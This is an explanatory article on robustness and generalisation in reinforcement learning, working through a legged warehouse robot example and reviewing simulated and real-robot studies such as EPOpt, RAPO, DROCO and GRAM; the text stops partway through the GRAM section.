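# Robustness and generalisation in reinforcement learning for driving, robotics and finance

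## What robustness and generalisation mean for a trained policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent acts on its surroundings, which change in response, and it receives a number, called the reward, that scores the result. Over many repetitions, a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that its actions earn more reward. Engineers have used the method to make robots walk, to drive simulated cars and to trade shares. Much of this training uses simulators or past data because learning from scratch on the real system is often too risky and requires too much data (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021).

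A controller trained this way will encounter conditions that its simulator misrepresented or left out, such as a wetter floor, more aggressive drivers or a change in market behaviour. Two properties then matter. Robustness is how little performance falls when something disturbs the environment within a stated range. Zero-shot generalisation is how well the controller performs, without further training, in environments it has never encountered. People often treat the two as the same property, which causes confusion.

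The running example is an invented legged robot that carries parcels across a warehouse. At each time step, the state is the robot's position, speed and joint angles, the action is a set of motor commands, and the reward is the distance covered in that step, in metres. The policy, written $\pi$, is the trained rule that maps the agent's observations to its actions. The dynamics, written $P$, give the probability of each possible next state after an action, which depends on physical properties such as the robot's weight and the grip of its feet. Grand-Clément's lecture notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), combine the states, actions, rewards and dynamics with a distribution over starting states to form a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

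The usual score for a policy is its expected discounted return:

$$J(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$, gives less weight to later rewards. The expectation averages over randomness in the dynamics and in the policy's choices. With $\gamma=0.9$, a robot that covers one metre at every step for ever earns $1+0.9+0.81+\dots=10$. One that covers 0.6 metres a step earns 6.

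### Contexts, and three things to maximise

The warehouse may have more than one kind of floor. A context is the setting, or group of settings, that fixes one version of the environment, such as friction, payload or the style of the surrounding traffic. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015) introduced the idea in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* with websites in mind. A visitor's age, location and device affect how they respond to a page and stay constant during the visit, but the site may have to infer them from clicks. A contextual Markov decision process is a family of decision processes, one for each context $c$, that share the same states and actions. In the version relevant here, the contexts differ only in their dynamics, $P_c$, and the task stays the same.

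Kirk and colleagues use this framework to define a test of generalisation. The designer trains the policy on one set of contexts and measures its average return on another. A test context can be new and still be in-distribution, meaning within the range seen in training. If a simulator drew friction values at random between 0.2 and 0.8, a floor with friction 0.43 is probably new to the policy but still in-distribution. A floor with friction 0.05 is out-of-distribution, as is a sagging floor if every training floor was rigid.

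Designers who expect varied contexts can choose from three main objectives. Let $J(\pi,c)$ be the return under dynamics $P_c$, $p$ a distribution over training contexts, and $\mathcal{U}$ a set of possible dynamics.

$$\text{Domain randomisation:}\qquad \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{c\sim p}\big[J(\pi,c)\big]$$

$$\text{Robust training:}\qquad \max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{U}}\ J(\pi,P)$$

$$\text{Adaptive policy:}\qquad \max_{\pi,\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{c\sim p}\big[J(\pi_\phi,c)\big],\quad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t,\phi(h_t))$$

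Domain randomisation is a common way to address the sim-to-real gap, the difference between a simulator and the real system it represents. It draws a random context for each training run and maximises the average result. Kirk and colleagues argue that a wide enough range of simulated contexts makes it more likely that the real one will be close to them.

Robust training replaces the average return with the minimum return over the uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the objective as a zero-sum game in which one player picks the policy to raise the return and the other picks the dynamics to lower it. When the second player is a learned agent, the method is called adversarial training.

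An adaptive policy has an extra component, $\phi$, which estimates the context from the recent history $h_t$ of states and actions, and the policy acts on that estimate. Its weights stay fixed after training, so this still counts as zero-shot. The objective is an average, as in domain randomisation, but the policy also receives the context estimate. Queeney, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *GRAM*, a study of four-legged robots, assume that the true context is available in simulation during training and that the robot must infer it afterwards. Teacher-student training is the usual way to handle this difference. They also point out that the estimator's output may be useless on out-of-distribution histories, because it has learned only from in-distribution ones.

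Researchers use the word "robust" loosely. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, list domain randomisation alongside adversarial methods as robust, although it maximises average return and gives no worst-case guarantee. Domain randomisation and robust training should have separate names because that guarantee is the main advantage of robust training.

### What the worst case guarantees

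Suppose robust training returns a policy whose return in the worst environment of $\mathcal{U}$ is $v$. Then by the definition of a minimum

$$J(\pi,P)\ \ge\ v\quad\text{for every } P\in\mathcal{U}.$$

So $v$ is a lower bound on the policy's expected return, whichever member of the set is the real one. Individual runs can still return less than $v$ by chance.

The inequality depends on two conditions, the first of which is that the real dynamics lie in $\mathcal{U}$. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) defines this set as all dynamics within a distance $\rho$ of an estimated model, and takes $\rho$ from either statistical confidence intervals or domain knowledge. Confidence in the floor depends on this choice of $\rho$. If the set contains the true dynamics with 95% probability, the floor holds with at least 95% probability.

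Xu, Liu and colleagues note in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) that finding the minimum over an uncertainty set of unrestricted shape is NP-hard. In practice, this rules out exact solutions for large problems. Theorists respond by restricting the shape of the set, while practitioners mostly train an adversary and hope that it finds the bad cases. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, warn that such adversaries leave blind spots, and that the result can be unstable training or a policy more cautious than the problem requires. The minimum that a learned adversary finds is an estimate of $v$, and probably an optimistic one, since a stronger adversary could only lower it.

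The inequality gives no guarantee for environments outside $\mathcal{U}$, and extending it to them would require further assumptions. Kirk and colleagues observe that one can easily construct families of environments in which generalising to new contexts is impossible without strong knowledge of those contexts. A designer can enlarge $\mathcal{U}$, but adding environments never raises the minimum over the set, so wider coverage tends to come with a lower guaranteed minimum.

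### Grippy floors, slippery floors and foam

In the warehouse example, some floors are grippy and others slippery, and the robot's sensors cannot distinguish them in advance. Three policies are available.

The fast policy takes long strides. It covers a metre a step on a grippy floor and earns 10, but on a slippery floor it falls at once and earns 0. The careful policy shuffles 0.6 metres a step and earns 6 on both floors. The adaptive policy uses its first step to test the floor. On a grippy floor, that step earns nothing and the robot then takes long strides, for a return of $0.9\times10=9$. On a slippery floor, the robot skids back a short way during the test, which earns $-0.4$, and then shuffles, for a return of $-0.4+0.9\times6=5$.

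| Policy | Grippy floor | Slippery floor | Average, 90% of floors grippy | Worst of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 | 9.0 | 0 |
| Careful | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 |
| Adaptive | 9 | 5 | 8.6 | 5 |

If nine floors in ten have good grip, the fast policy has the highest average return, even though the robot falls on one floor in ten. The careful policy has the best worst-case return, but its average is three points lower. Many engineers would choose the adaptive policy, which is best on neither criterion but comes within 0.4 of the best average and within 1 of the best worst case.

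These rankings depend on the share of grippy floors, $q$. The fast policy averages $10q$ and the careful one always averages 6, so they tie at $q=0.6$. Below that, the careful policy has the higher average, so choosing it over the fast one doesn't require a worst-case objective. The adaptive policy averages $5+4q$, which beats both for any $q$ between 25% and about 83%. Robust training selects the careful policy at every $q$ because $q$ does not appear in its objective. In domain randomisation, the designer sets $q$ and need not use the true value. A designer who trains on equal numbers of each floor will find averages of 5 for the fast policy, 6 for the careful one and 7 for the adaptive one. They will then deploy the adaptive policy in the 90% grippy warehouse, where its average return is 8.6.

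In this example, the robot would not have to trade average against worst-case performance if each floor had a reliable label. It would stride on the grippy floors and shuffle on the slippery ones, averaging 9.6 with a worst case of 6, which is at least as good as every row of the table on both measures. The adaptive policy falls one point short because it must first find out which floor it is on. Hallak and colleagues note that some loss is unavoidable until the agent has identified the context, and they suggest optimising the worst case when an episode is too short to identify it. However, *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recounts experiments by Benjamins and colleagues in which direct access to the context did not always help a policy, even though a policy can in principle ignore information it does not need.

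Suppose both policies are then tested on a third floor, soft foam, which no training run included. The fast policy's long strides carry the robot forward at 0.2 metres a step, for a return of 2. The careful policy's shuffling feet sink in, so it moves at only 0.1 metres a step, for a return of 1. The careful policy does worse on foam even though its worst case in training was far better. This breaks no guarantee, because foam was never in the set. Nobody could have predicted this result from the table, because its other numbers would be the same if the two foam scores were swapped.

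Researchers often report a generalisation gap, the average return in training contexts minus the average return in test contexts, but this measure can favour a policy that performs worse in the test. When 90% of the training floors are grippy and the test floor is foam, the fast policy's gap is $9-2=7$ and the careful policy's is $6-1=5$. By this measure the careful policy generalises better, although it covers half the distance the fast policy does on foam. Kirk and colleagues note that a policy acting at random is likely to get a perfect gap of zero, and they recommend test performance as the main measure, with the gap as a supplement.

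If the designer had thought to include foam in the uncertainty set, the careful policy's worst case would have fallen from 6 to 1, which is still better than the fast policy's 0.

### Two claims in one word

When researchers write of a "trade-off" between robustness and performance, they may mean that robustness lowers nominal performance, which is performance under the conditions the designers expect most of the time, or that it lowers performance in unseen environments. The careful policy illustrates both, since it loses 4 points on the grippy floor and 1 on foam. If the foam scores were swapped, it would illustrate only the drop in nominal performance.

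If a policy maximises return in the nominal environment, no other policy can beat it there, including a robust one. Choosing the robust policy therefore loses zero or more nominal return, and the size of the loss depends on the problem. *First-order Policy Optimization for Robust Markov Decision Process* (2022) constructs a small example in which turning left is optimal but fails badly after a slight change in the dynamics, while turning right is almost as good in the original environment and optimal in the changed one. The benefit of robustness can be as large as the scale of returns allows. *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2021) proves that, even with only two possible models, the non-robust policy's worst-case return can trail the robust policy's by an amount proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)$, the same factor that turned one metre a step into a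 return of 10. These results assume perfect optimisation. Real training runs find neither the best nominal policy nor the best robust one, so the measured loss in nominal return can be larger than the theory implies, or negative.

There is no comparable argument for or against the claim about unseen environments, and many researchers expect the opposite. Queeney and colleagues describe robust training as a route to out-of-distribution generalisation that sacrifices in-distribution performance, and Kim and Sreenath report that their method improves generalisation to out-of-distribution dynamics. This hope is reasonable where unseen environments resemble the disturbances in training. A robot trained to withstand shoves may well cope with a gust of wind, but it may also have learned a low, stiff gait that works badly on foam. Only experiments can show which of these happens, and their results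 apply only to the environments tested.

### Where the idea came from

The suspicion that making a policy more robust worsens its ordinary performance came to reinforcement learning largely from image recognition. By around 2018, researchers knew that tiny, deliberate changes to an image could make a classifier mislabel it, and that training on such altered images gave some protection. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that this protection can unavoidably reduce accuracy on unaltered data. In the paper's model, each example has one robust feature that agrees with the correct label, say, 95% of the time, and many weak features that are each only slightly informative. A classifier that averages the weak features gets more than 99% of examples right. However, an adversary who can change every feature slightly can reverse all the weak features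 together, but not the robust one. Any classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy in this model therefore has at most 19% accuracy under attack, while one that uses only the robust feature gets 95% with or without an attack.

Adversarial training reduced ordinary accuracy more on real photographs. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images, it cut ordinary accuracy from 92.20% to 79.57% and raised accuracy under attack from 0.00% to 41.93%, when the attacker could shift each pixel by up to 8 parts in 255. But Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when there were few training examples, particularly of handwritten digits.

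In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) tested a physical robot that follows a person from about one metre away. A neural network translated laser range scans into motor commands. They trained it either normally or under one of three increasingly strict versions of a rule that forbade driving forward when a scan showed an obstacle within 20 centimetres. The normally trained network completed all seven test scenarios, while the others completed five, four and none as the rule grew stricter, a clear trend despite the small test. However, a doctored scan could make the normally trained network drive the robot forward into a large object ten centimetres away, while the other networks were provably immune to this.

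In a follow-up, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) tested 456 models to see whether newer techniques had removed the problem. They concluded that the loss in ordinary accuracy still outweighed the gain in robustness. In one experiment, networks learned to steer a car from summer and winter footage and then drove in simulation, where they also faced autumn and night conditions absent from training. Adversarial training increased crashes in these unseen conditions too, most of all in autumn, and ordinary training gave the best driving across all four conditions. In gesture recognition, an advanced form of adversarial training did not reduce the accuracy of the largest network tested, which scored 88.9% with it and 85.9% without it. However, a smaller network with ordinary training reached 94.1%.

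These studies are part of the question's history, but they differ from the example of the warehouse robot in two ways. Their networks learned from labelled examples, not rewards, and the disturbance changed what the network observed while the road or obstacle itself stayed the same. When the dynamics change, the observations remain accurate but the same action has a different result. Xu and colleagues write separate worst-case objectives for disturbed observations, actions and transitions. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a benchmark covering 17 algorithms, likewise treats shifts in observation, action and dynamics as distinct problems. A slippery floor stays slippery from one step to the next, so a robot can detect it from its own skids and adjust. An attacker who alters every camera image afresh leaves the robot much less to infer from. A loss of performance measured on altered images may therefore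 be smaller, or vanish, when friction changes instead.

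## Simulated control tasks: training against disturbances and testing on changed physics

These claims are easiest to test in a physics simulator, where an experimenter can make a robot heavier or a joint stiffer by changing a number. Most of the studies below used the MuJoCo simulator or a similar one, with a few standard bodies: Hopper, a single hopping leg; Walker2d, a pair of legs; HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner; and Ant, which has four legs.

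### Early evidence, 2017 to 2019

Later work still borrows tests from the oldest experiments and uses their methods as baselines. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, showed that an agent with a perfect training score can fail dangerously in a new environment. Their simplest environment was a five-by-five grid containing the agent, a goal and one cell of lava. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for touching the lava. A run that did neither ended after 50 steps with a reward of 0. The agent was a deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward of each available action and takes the action with the highest estimate. They trained it on a fixed number of layouts until it had mastered them, then tested it on new ones. Even with 1,000 training layouts, it sometimes walked into the lava,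 when it could have failed harmlessly by running out of time.

These tests changed only the starting layout, not the rules of movement, so training against a worst case over dynamics would not have addressed the failure. Kenton and colleagues tried averaging the estimates of nine separately trained networks. They also tried training a classifier on the record of fatal moves and using it to block any action that looked fatal. Each method reduced deaths, but with more than 100 training layouts, the agent with the classifier solved fewer new layouts than the plain agent, possibly because the classifier also blocked safe moves.

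Averaging did not help in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent jumps over lava to reach a coin. Groups of five agents, trained on 10, 25, 50 or 200 levels, fell into the lava about as often as single agents did. Kenton and colleagues suspect that this is because of timing, since lava is one move away in the grid, while in CoinRun a bad jump makes a fall unavoidable several steps before the agent lands. Disagreement among the five agents still helped to predict a fall one step ahead, and could be used to trigger a call for human help. It was less useful for predicting falls ten steps ahead, or after training on more levels.

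In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) had already trained simulated robots while a second learned agent applied forces to destabilise them, then tested the robots with a different torso mass and different friction. They were therefore testing whether resistance to one kind of disturbance carries over to another. It might, because a heavier torso takes more force to accelerate. To the controller, the extra mass resembles a push that opposes every change in velocity, which a strong enough adversary can imitate. When Kim and Sreenath retested the method in 2026 on a simulated drone, it lowered the crash rate in unfamiliar conditions from 40% to 25%, but raised the tracking error in ordinary conditions from 7.5 to 8.4 centimetres.

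### Inside and beyond the training range

*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) separated two tests that others had often conflated. Interpolation tests an agent on physics from the training distribution, and extrapolation tests it on physics outside that distribution. The paper used six tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, driving a car up a hill, swinging up a two-link pendulum, holding a pendulum upright, walking 20 metres as HalfCheetah, and walking the same distance as Hopper.

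Each task came in three versions. In the fixed version of HalfCheetah, for instance, joint friction was always 0.8. In the random version it varied between 0.5 and 1.1, and in the extreme version it was between 0.2 and 0.5 or between 1.1 and 1.4. Body density and motor power varied in the same way, so in the extreme version every parameter was outside its range in the random version.

The interpolation score is the success rate of policies trained and tested on the random version. The extrapolation score is the geometric mean of three success rates: trained on fixed and tested on random, trained on fixed and tested on extreme, and trained on random and tested on extreme. Because the mean is geometric, one near-zero rate pulls the whole score down.

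Packer and colleagues compared two general-purpose algorithms, A2C and PPO, with two specialised methods that run on top of them. EPOpt, the robust method, runs 100 episodes, each with newly drawn physics, and trains only on the ten with the lowest reward. Training on all 100 would be domain randomisation, and training on only the worst would come close to robust training. RL², the adaptive method, uses a network with memory to infer the physics. Each algorithm trained for 15,000 episodes. The table gives average success rates over the six tasks, in per cent.

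| Algorithm | Fixed version | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78.1 | 76.6 | 63.7 |
| PPO | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |
| EPOpt on A2C | 2.5 | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| EPOpt on PPO | 85.4 | 85.2 | 59.3 |
| RL² on A2C | 45.8 | 46.3 | 33.5 |
| RL² on PPO | 22.2 | 29.9 | 21.4 |

Packer and colleagues concluded that the plain algorithms generalise better than the specialised ones. That is fair as far as reliability goes, since EPOpt on A2C failed to learn even the fixed tasks. But EPOpt on PPO generalised better than PPO alone, scoring about 15 points higher in interpolation and 11 in extrapolation. It also scored 7 points higher on the fixed tasks, but that difference is smaller than the spread between runs and may be luck.

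EPOpt did better than PPO on HalfCheetah, Hopper and the upright pendulum, but worse on the other three tasks. Packer and colleagues point out that the first three tasks have continuous actions, such as an adjustable force, while the others offer a choice of two or three pushes. On Hopper, PPO's score without EPOpt fell from 85.5% in the fixed version to 39.7% in interpolation and 10.4% in extrapolation. EPOpt nearly doubled the interpolation score.

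EPOpt seems to have the same advantage over PPO outside the training range as inside it. Its extrapolation score is 70% of its interpolation score, compared with 69% for PPO alone. A2C, which has no robust component, kept 83% and had the best extrapolation score in the table. Switching from PPO to A2C therefore improved extrapolation more than adding EPOpt to PPO did. However, the extrapolation score is a crude measure of EPOpt's effect, because two of its three parts come from policies trained on fixed physics, where EPOpt cannot select harder physics and can only train on episodes that went badly by chance.

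RL² found a working policy for only a few of the fixed tasks, so its average scores are weak evidence of how well it adapts. Even on those tasks, it sometimes struggled once the physics varied, as it did on HalfCheetah with A2C. It clearly succeeded only on the upright pendulum, where RL² with A2C scored 99.8% in interpolation and 81.8% in extrapolation.

### Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization

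Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization (RAPO; Kim and Sreenath, April 2026) keeps the worst-case objective but changes how training finds the worst case. A learned adversary can miss the true worst case, and so can a collection of simulators, because it may lie between the simulators. RAPO rewrites the problem so that the only unknown is a single number.

Suppose that at one step in the simulator, the warehouse robot has a 90% chance of keeping its footing, with an expected return of 10, and a 10% chance of slipping, with a return of 0. The average is 9. The uncertainty set contains every pair of probabilities within a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of $\epsilon$ from these. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. With $\epsilon=0.154$, the adversary can raise the chance of a slip to at most 30%, which gives a worst-case value of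 7.

With two outcomes that is easy to find by trial. With a continuum of possible next states it isn't, and RAPO uses an equivalent formula, the dual form:

$$\min_{p:\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\hat p)\le\epsilon}\mathbb{E}_{p}[V]\;=\;\max_{\eta>0}\left\{-\frac{1}{\eta}\log\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\big[e^{-\eta V}\big]-\frac{\epsilon}{\eta}\right\}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the simulator's distribution over next states, $V$ is the expected return from each of them, and $\eta$ is what Kim and Sreenath call the temperature. In the example the best $\eta$ is about 0.135, and the right-hand side then equals 7. The formula in effect multiplies the probability of each outcome by $e^{-\eta V}$ and rescales, so bad outcomes gain weight. An $\eta$ near zero changes almost nothing, while a very large one makes the slip almost certain. Making it fully certain would need a budget of $\ln 10\approx2.3$, so a method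 that assumes the worst sampled outcome is more pessimistic than the budget allows.

The right $\eta$ depends on the state and action, since a robot in mid-stride has more ways to fall than one standing still. Solving for it every time is slow, so RAPO trains a second network, AdvNet, to predict it. At each training step, the algorithm samples several possible next states, estimates their values and combines them using the predicted $\eta$. The policy then trains on this pessimistic value instead of the ordinary average. In Kim and Sreenath's pseudocode, the robot runs in the unmodified simulator and the pessimism enters through the value estimates, although they describe the method as steering rollouts, or simulated runs, towards bad outcomes.

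Errors in $\eta$ do limited harm because the resulting error in value grows only with their square. The pseudocode also corrects each prediction with a numerical search that brings it back within the budget, so AdvNet may save less computation than the description suggests.

AdvNet deals with single steps that go badly, but a heavier body affects the whole run. To handle such changes, RAPO keeps a set of simulators with different physics and gives more weight to those where the current policy does worst. If $\rho_k$ is the starting weight of simulator $k$, and $h_k$ is the average value of the states the policy reaches in it, the new weight is proportional to $\rho_k e^{-\beta h_k}$, rescaled so that the weights add up to one. With three equally weighted simulators whose average values are 10, 8 and 4, and $\beta=0.25$, the weights become 14%, 23% and 63%. A second KL budget limits $\beta$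 so that the easier simulators never drop out. Setting $\beta$ to zero and removing AdvNet gives domain randomisation.

Kim and Sreenath first tested RAPO on Walker2d, scaling mass, inertia, friction and motor torque one at a time from 0.5 to 1.5 times normal. They counted 0.8 to 1.2 as in-distribution. Within that range, RAPO roughly matched PPO. Outside it, PPO's performance collapsed, domain randomisation delayed the decline, adversarial training was unstable and EPOpt was overcautious, while RAPO lost only a modest part of its return. RAPO also did best on Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper. Removing either of its two components made the policy less robust, and removing both had the worst effect. Raising friction above normal barely affected any policy, so the upper half of the friction range hardly tests robustness.

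In their harder task, a simulated drone had to carry a payload on a flexible cable along a set path. In ordinary conditions, the payload weighed up to 0.25 kilograms and the cable was up to half a metre long. In the unfamiliar conditions, the payload weighed 0.5 kilograms, the cable was a metre long, and random forces could be up to twice as strong.

| Method | Error, ordinary (cm) | Error, unfamiliar (cm) | Crashes, unfamiliar |
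|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7.5 | 18.2 | 40% |
| Domain randomisation | 7.8 | 14.6 | 12% |
| EPOpt | 9.1 | 13.9 | 16% |
| Adversarial training | 8.4 | 15.2 | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 | 9.4 | 0% |

Under ordinary conditions, EPOpt's error is 21% higher than PPO's and adversarial training's is 12% higher, as the trade-off predicts. RAPO's is 1% higher. The older robust methods also crashed more often than domain randomisation, so on this task a worst-case objective alone was not enough to outperform training on varied conditions.

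The errors exclude runs that crashed, which makes the methods that crashed most look better, so they probably understate RAPO's lead. The crash rates are less reliable. Kim and Sreenath say they are based on 20 runs, but rates from 20 runs must be multiples of 5%, and 12% and 16% are not. Zero crashes in 20 runs is also consistent with a true crash rate of up to about 14%. RAPO had the same number of simulated runs as the other methods but used more computation per step.

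### A jammed joint and a changed body

The unfamiliar drone differed from the training drones only in degree. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (Qiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also tested differences in kind. Its method, DROCO, learns offline, from recorded data with no trial and error of its own. It combines a small dataset from the target robot with a larger one, about a million steps, from a robot with different dynamics. In one pairing, the second robot was a HalfCheetah whose rear thigh joint was nearly jammed, with only 1% of its normal range of motion.

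DROCO applies pessimism only to the borrowed data. It first trains several models, seven by default, to predict how the target robot moves. For each step in the borrowed data, the models predict where that robot would have ended up, and DROCO uses the prediction with the lowest estimated value. An adjustable coefficient sets the strength of this penalty.

Qiao and colleagues built DROCO after finding that existing methods were fragile. IGDF, which filters the borrowed data but doesn't account for later disturbances, lost 72.4% of its score on Hopper under severe joint restrictions, even when trained with all the target robot's data. With only a tenth of that data, its score fell by 66.9% under a mild change of body shape, compared with 21.8% when it had all the data. They think the policy overfits the small dataset.

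They then trained DROCO, IGDF and a third method, OTDF, on the jammed-joint HalfCheetah data and disturbed the robot in three ways. They restricted its joints, changed the size of its limbs, or let an adversary replace each next state with the lowest-valued state within a fixed radius. The table shows how much of its undisturbed score each policy lost.

| Disturbance | DROCO | OTDF | IGDF |
|---|---|---|---|
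| Joint restriction, mild | 19.3% | over 50% | over 50% |
| Body shape, mild | 42.1% | 62.4% | 78.9% |
| Adversarial shift, largest | 37.9% | 73.6% | 84.0% |

Percentage losses can make a policy that starts with a low score look better than it is. DROCO did start below OTDF here, at 67.4 against 79.6 on a scale where 100 is expert performance, but it scored higher after the body-shape change, when the scores work out at about 39 for DROCO, 30 for OTDF and 10 for IGDF. DROCO's lower starting score was also not typical. Across 16 datasets that used joint restrictions, it had the highest undisturbed score on nine, and its total was 14% above the next best.

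DROCO lost more than twice as much performance under a mild body-shape change as under a mild joint restriction. Qiao and colleagues attribute this to the borrowed data, which contained a restricted joint but no altered bodies. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because "mild" has no common scale across the two kinds of change, and shortening a thigh may do more damage than restricting a joint. A direct test would train the same robot on altered-body data and see whether the pattern reverses. They also ran disturbance tests on Hopper and Ant policies trained with altered-body data and on Walker2d policies trained with joint restrictions, but each robot had only one kind of borrowed data.

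The results under adversarial shifts also suggest that the explanation is incomplete. DROCO kept a clear lead over both rivals under these shifts, although the borrowed data did not contain them either. The shifts closely resemble the pessimism in DROCO's training, which looks for low-valued states near the expected next state. Which shifts the policy can withstand probably depends on the form of that pessimism as well as on the data. A limb of a different length changes every step of a run in the same direction, which a search among nearby next states may not capture.

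### Adding robustness after training

The methods so far fix the degree of caution during training. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026) adds caution to an agent that has already been trained. The agent must have learned both a policy and a model that predicts the next state and reward. Before each action, a planner starts from the policy's proposed actions and simulates variations on them several steps ahead. It shifts every predicted state, within a fixed radius, in the direction that most lowers that state's estimated value. It then chooses the action that does best under these pessimistic predictions. No network weights change, so an engineer can set the radius after training or switch the planner off to restore the original policy.

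A planner of this kind can exploit errors in the learned model and find plans that work only in that model. The method therefore runs several models and cuts a simulation short when their predictions differ. Without this safeguard, the planner did worse than the original policy on Reacher, a task in which a simulated arm reaches for a target.

With the safeguard, the method reduced the loss of performance in every test. The tests changed torso mass and friction on Hopper, and damping and gearing on Reacher, one at a time and two together, with five trained agents per robot. On Reacher, ordinary planning without the pessimistic shifts already gave a good part of the benefit, so worst-case reasoning does not explain all of the improvement. On Hopper, increasing the radius improved performance up to a point and then reduced it.

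The main drawback is computation time. On a fast consumer graphics card, each decision took 0.015 seconds for Reacher and 0.09 seconds for Hopper. Hopper could therefore make about eleven decisions a second, which is slow for a machine that has to keep its balance. That speed was measured when planning 20 steps ahead, but the listed setting for Hopper is 40, which presumably takes longer.

The method also loses the formal guarantee. The planner evaluates states with the value function from ordinary training, which assumes that nothing will go wrong later, so looking further ahead makes the estimate more pessimistic but not necessarily closer to the true worst case. The agent gets no further training, but someone has to choose the radius and the cut-off. The published procedure adjusts them until robustness stops improving, which seems to require testing on disturbed physics first.

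### The unseen changes that robust training covered

Robust training did best in these tasks when a quantity that had varied in training took more extreme values in the test, such as a heavier payload, a longer cable or weaker motors. RAPO handled such changes with almost no loss of performance under nominal conditions. EPOpt handled them on half of Packer and colleagues' tasks. It also brought gains on the drone, but noticeably increased the error under nominal conditions.

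The worst-case guarantee does not explain this success. A KL budget can only change the probabilities of next states that are already possible under the reference model. In a simulator without randomness, a Walker2d with 1.5 times its normal mass will generally move to states that none of the training simulators produce, so it lies outside the uncertainty set however large the budget. A likelier explanation is that the physics changes smoothly with mass, so a gait that is stable with some margin at 1.2 times normal mass keeps some of that margin at 1.5 times. DROCO and the post-hoc planner measure distance between the states themselves, so their uncertainty sets can include next states that the reference model never produces. But their radius is measured in joint angles and speeds, so it is hard to tell how much extra mass it covers.

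Protection against one kind of disturbance only partly carried over to another. Training against pushes made the drone crash less often, but it still crashed in a quarter of runs. DROCO lost two-fifths of its score when the body changed slightly, though its rivals lost more. No test changed the physics as much as the soft foam in the warehouse example. Changing masses, frictions or limb lengths only changes values in the simulator's equations, whereas a floor that gives way adds forces that the equations for a rigid floor don't include.

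## A four-legged robot tested with heavy loads, slippery floors and foam

Queeney and colleagues tested the Go2, a four-legged robot sold by Unitree, on soft foam. They compared a robust policy and an adaptive policy with their own method, GRAM (Generalization in Deep RL with a Robust Adaptation Module), which combines the two approaches. The first version of their paper, posted in December 2024, had results only from simulation. The version published in *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters* in May 2026 adds 105 controlled trials on the real robot. They trained all the policies in the same simulator and on the same range of conditions, so the differences between the policies come mostly from the training method.

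### Training the adaptive policy and the robust policy

The robot must follow a commanded velocity. Fifty times a second, the policy reads the joint angles and speeds, the tilt of the body and how fast it is turning, and sets a target angle for each of the 12 joints. The robot has no camera. All training took place in simulation, on flat, solid ground. Each simulated robot received a random context: floor friction between 0.05 and 4.5 times normal, a body between 1 kg lighter and 3 kg heavier than normal, motors at 80% to 120% of their usual strength, and joint-angle errors of up to 0.1 radians, or about six degrees.

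The adaptive policy learned through teacher-student training, which has two stages. In the first, the policy (the teacher) has access to the true context. A small network called the context encoder, $f$, compresses the friction, payload, motor strengths and joint errors into eight numbers, $z$. The policy receives $z$ along with the sensor readings, and reinforcement learning adjusts both networks to raise the average reward. The encoder learns whatever summary helps the policy to act, so nobody assigns meanings to the eight numbers.

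The second stage trains the estimator, $\phi$, to reproduce $z$ from the last 16 steps of observations and actions, about a third of a second. This stage is ordinary supervised learning, because the simulator can supply the right answer. Training minimises the average squared error

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|f(c)-\phi(h_t)\|^2\big]$$

where $c$ is the true context and $h_t$ the recent history. The policy acting on $\phi$'s estimate is the student. It controls the simulated robot while $\phi$ learns, so the training data include the histories that its own wrong estimates produce.

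The robust policy receives only the sensor readings. It trained on the same random contexts, but with an adversary that pushed the robot's body horizontally 5% of the time. If each time step is a separate draw, that is two or three pushes a second. Each push abruptly changed the robot's speed by a random amount, up to a limit that rose from zero to one metre per second during training. The adversary learned which direction did the most damage. It could not alter the payload, the friction or the ground, so training considers the worst case only for pushes and still averages over contexts. Any benefit from the adversary with heavy loads or on foam therefore has to carry over from training against pushes.

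### How GRAM moves towards its robust mode

GRAM uses a single policy network with two modes. In the adaptive mode, the network receives $z$, as the teacher does. In the robust mode, it receives eight zeros instead, and the adversary pushes the robot only in this mode. Every training update combines data from both modes. The simulated robots switch modes between updates, about every half second with the first version's settings, so one run can include several periods in each mode.

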